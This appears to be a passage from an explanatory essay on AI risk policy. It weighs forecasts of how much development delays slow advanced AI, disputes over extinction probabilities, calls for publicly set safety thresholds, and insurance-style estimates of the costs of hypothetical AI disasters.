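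The two statements measure different things. Amodei compared the delay with the leads that US developers have over each other, which are rarely more than a few months. If a company leads by three months, six weeks is almost half its lead. The AI Futures Project estimated how much later dangerous AI would arrive. Other research continues while pretraining waits, so most of the six-week delay would not affect that date. A delay can therefore use up much of a company's lead and still barely change when dangerous AI arrives. Giving a number revealed this distinction, which the phrase "very substantial" had hidden.

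The estimate depends on a model of how quickly AI will speed up its own development, which nobody can yet check against the events it predicts. Lifland thinks the estimate slightly understates the delay's effect, and he mainly uses it to compare the delay with another measure. Anthropic had also agreed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for AI research. Lifland's group estimates that if Anthropic kept doing this while AI progress accelerated, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The waiting period therefore looks more useful than the pretraining delay for slowing AI. This would hold even if the figure of two or three days were far off, as long as the model is right that research continues at nearly full speed.

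Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, considered a longer version of the same policy. They estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and they concluded that his proposals would not cause that long a delay. The true delay would have to be almost three times their estimate to reach even one year, so their conclusion would hold even if the estimate had a fairly large error. But their work does not independently support Lifland's, because both used the AI Futures Project's model. If that model is wrong about how much research depends on the newest AI, both results will be wrong.

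Neither result measures how much safer anyone would be. Anthropic delayed pretraining mainly to improve its security and the alignment of its next model. Using the six weeks well could reduce the risk a great deal while hardly changing when dangerous capabilities arrive, but even a much longer delay might not help if the time were used badly. The estimate of "two to three days" is reasonable, but it doesn't measure the value of the pause, and a critic who quotes it that way is misusing it. Lifland's group also has a position in the debate, since it wants governments to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown.

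### The dispute over extinction probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to human extinction from AI has happened. The second is to calculate from a reliable theory. Scientists can estimate how often large asteroids hit because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but no such theory exists for AI. The third is personal judgment, and forecasters' judgments about AI differ enormously.

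In a 2022 forecasting tournament, participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least 100 times lower.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters' records on other questions can't justify trusting their estimates of very small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster scored higher on a logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

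These huge figures come partly from the setup. If both forecasters answered the same questions, all with true probabilities spread evenly below 1%, about 1,000 questions would usually be enough. The cautious forecaster would expect ten of the events to happen, but only about five would. Testing on many comparable rare events can therefore reveal a habit of overestimating small risks. Extinction has no comparable events, so the objection holds there. It is weaker for oversight bodies, because a government can plant comparable cases.

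Narayanan and Kapoor also make an argument about legitimacy. A government that restricts people owes them a justification, and the two don't think a forecaster's hunch is enough. Stating the hunch as a number may not even make it clear, because people differ on what counts as a low risk. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

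Defenders of forecasting reply that people who reject probabilities still make predictions. Someone who calls a risk "negligible", or says that a restriction would do more harm than good, is making an estimate without giving a number. Narayanan and Kapoor do this when they write that policies restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. When two people state their probabilities, others can see how much they disagree and, from later changes, what each person learned from events.

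The reply is most convincing when the outcome is soon known. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined estimate of the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on February 11. Russia invaded on February 24. Readers could see the estimate change with new evidence and then compare it with what happened. A forecast of extinction by 2100 can't be tested this way, although forecasts of the steps leading toward it might be.

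The two sides are closer on those shorter-term forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones if the outcome is clear and matters in the real world. The European code already requires companies to make a similar forecast by estimating when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the AI Office could later compare the forecasts with what happened.

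Amodei has a different objection to a single probability of disaster. He argues that the risk isn't fixed, because it depends on what developers and governments do. For an official, the useful estimate is how much the risk would change if, say, a regulator delayed a release or hired another evaluator. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland takes Amodei to believe that a domestic slowdown would probably be enough, and disagrees. He thinks reducing the risk enough would take many years and an international agreement. Neither says how small "very small" is, so it is hard to tell how much they disagree about the danger and how much about what level of risk is acceptable.

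### Who decides how safe is safe enough

Other critics want AI developers to face stricter numerical standards. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, which is mainly about military AI, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that developers have adopted the vocabulary of safety engineering but not its standards. In engineering, society first decides how much risk it will tolerate, and a safety case then presents evidence that a system stays within that limit. They object that Google DeepMind's framework instead uses safety cases to set targets. They also criticize developers for promising to avoid a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining one or saying how unlikely it must be.

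They contrast this with safety integrity levels, which engineers use to specify how reliable a protective system must be. A system at level 1, the lowest, fails 1% to 10% of the times it has to act, while a system at level 4 fails 0.001% to 0.01% of the time. In the three-body example, a single oversight body that misses 10% of dangers would only just reach level 1. The three together would also be at level 1 if β were 0.1, but at level 2 if β were 0.01. A government could use the scale to set a clear requirement, but whether the bodies met it would depend on β, the hardest input to estimate.

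Khlaaf and Myers West base much of their case on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with measuring the risk, and that society decides how much to accept. This is a strong objection to the European code, which lets each company write and justify its own standard for acceptable risk. The AI Office can question the standard, but the company has an interest in proposing one it can meet.

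Their account of nuclear regulation as a model is too generous. The Atomic Energy Commission withheld an unwelcome study, and later regulators could not show that accident rates were as low as they said. Publicly chosen thresholds would stop developers from setting their own limits but would not make the risk estimates more reliable.

Governments also can't simply apply old risk thresholds to AI. Starr suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death per 10,000 people per year. A technology with a one in 10,000 chance each year of killing everyone would expose each person to the same risk, but few people would consider it safe enough, since the chance of extinction over a century would be about 1%. Khlaaf and Myers West note that democracies also consider societal risk, the probability of a single event with many deaths, so an AI threshold would need to cover both this and the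 risk to each person.

They disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about whether numbers should have authority in safety policy, though both pairs distrust claims about existential risk and want public decisions to have public justifications. A government could accept part of each argument by limiting how often an oversight body may miss planted dangers, which it can measure, without setting a limit for extinction risk, which it can't measure.

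### Putting a price on imagined disasters

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose that the US government collect estimates of what hypothetical disasters would cost. They base the proposal on the terrorism insurance program behind the imaginary attack on Atlanta. Each year the Treasury describes an attack in detail, and insurers estimate what they and the government would have to pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centers in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider with malware. Insurers receive the coordinates of the crash and assumptions about how soon the cloud service recovers.

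The exercise is unusually broad because all but the smallest insurers in this market have had to take part since 2017. At least 90% of the relevant companies respond. Estimates suggest that more than 700 took part in 2017, compared with 57 firms in a 2023 exercise run by Lloyd's, the London insurance market. The program costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year. An AI version could start with disasters whose damage insurers already know how to assess, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

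The program estimates what an attack would cost if it happened, but not how likely it is. This avoids the hardest estimate but limits how a government can use the results. One modeled attack on nuclear plants would cost more than $240 billion. If it had a one in 1,000 chance each year, the expected loss would be about $240 million a year, but at one in 100,000 it would be about $2.4 million. Those figures could justify very different spending on prevention.

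This also weakens Carpenter and colleagues' claim that the discipline of underwriting would calm exaggerated fears. An insurer may notice that a scenario's damage is implausible, but if it has to assume that the attack succeeds, its estimate doesn't test whether the attack itself is plausible. Under the earlier proposal in *Dark Speculation*, underwriters would also estimate probabilities, which would test this but bring back the problem of estimating rare events.

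Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that AI disasters might spread much further than a terrorist attack and set off other disasters. They argue that the scenarios would be useful even if the damage estimates were poor, because writing scenarios makes people think of countermeasures. For instance, an AI scenario could lead officials to ask which oversight body would have noticed the danger and whether it could have acted in time, questions they could answer without a probability.

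The totals could still seem more reliable than they are because so many insurers contribute to them. Moody's, a risk analytics firm, is developing a commercial tool that sorts losses into the program's categories. Such tools could make the exercise cheaper and more consistent, but if hundreds of insurers used the same one, an error in it would affect all their answers.
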